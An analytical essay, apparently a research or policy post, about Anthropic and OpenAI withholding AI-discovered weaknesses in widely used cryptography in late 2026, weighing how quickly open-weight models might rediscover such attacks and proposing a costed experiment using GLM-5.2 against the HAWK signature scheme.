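In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a discovery as well as the models that made it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the companies named no algorithm and said the public faced no immediate threat. The findings don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies won't publish their methods.

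A practical attack on a cipher is very easy to check. The attacker creates a pair of keys, gives the model only the public one, and tests whether the model's method recovers the private one. Almost no wrong answer would pass. If an open-weight model has any realistic chance of finding such an attack, someone with enough money can run it until it succeeds, without alerting anybody. Keeping the method secret then protects only against people who can't afford the search.

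Some cryptographic results are harder to confirm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. When an attack is faster in theory but would still take too long to run, the searcher has to test it on smaller keys and work out whether the advantage carries over to full-sized ones. It may not, so false positives are possible again. But an attacker who wants to read messages or forge signatures needs a practical attack, which they can confirm by running it.

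The statement also helps anyone searching for the weaknesses, who now knows that they exist, that they are mathematical, and that they don't extend to the post-quantum standards. This makes an expensive search look more worthwhile, much as pointing models to the right function made the FreeBSD flaw easier to find. The companies could hardly avoid disclosing some of this, because they had to explain why everyone should change their cryptography.

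Two companies made such discoveries within months, which suggests that the discoveries didn't depend on extraordinary luck. But it's unclear from the statement whether the companies found the same weaknesses, and both used models stronger than any available to the public. If open-weight models trailed by the four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking, they would reach this level between April and July 2027, just as Anthropic and OpenAI finish changing their own systems. Nobody has shown that the same lag applies to cryptographic research. The lag could be longer because the models are unreleased, or it could end sooner because the companies made the discoveries some time before announcing them. Repeated sampling could also help open-weight models reach this level sooner. Many other organisations will probably take longer to change their systems, and doing so doesn't protect old encrypted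 messages that someone has recorded and can decrypt later.

Researchers could use HAWK to estimate how long this kind of secrecy can last. GLM-5.2's weights came out in June, before Anthropic published the attack, so the model can't have learned it in training. Researchers could ask GLM-5.2 to attack HAWK a thousand times, with small keys for checking partial progress. At AISI's July price, a thousand runs of 100 million tokens each would cost about $46,000. One genuine success would mean that an open-weight model could have found the attack while it was still secret. If all thousand runs failed, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate a success would cost about $15,000 on average.
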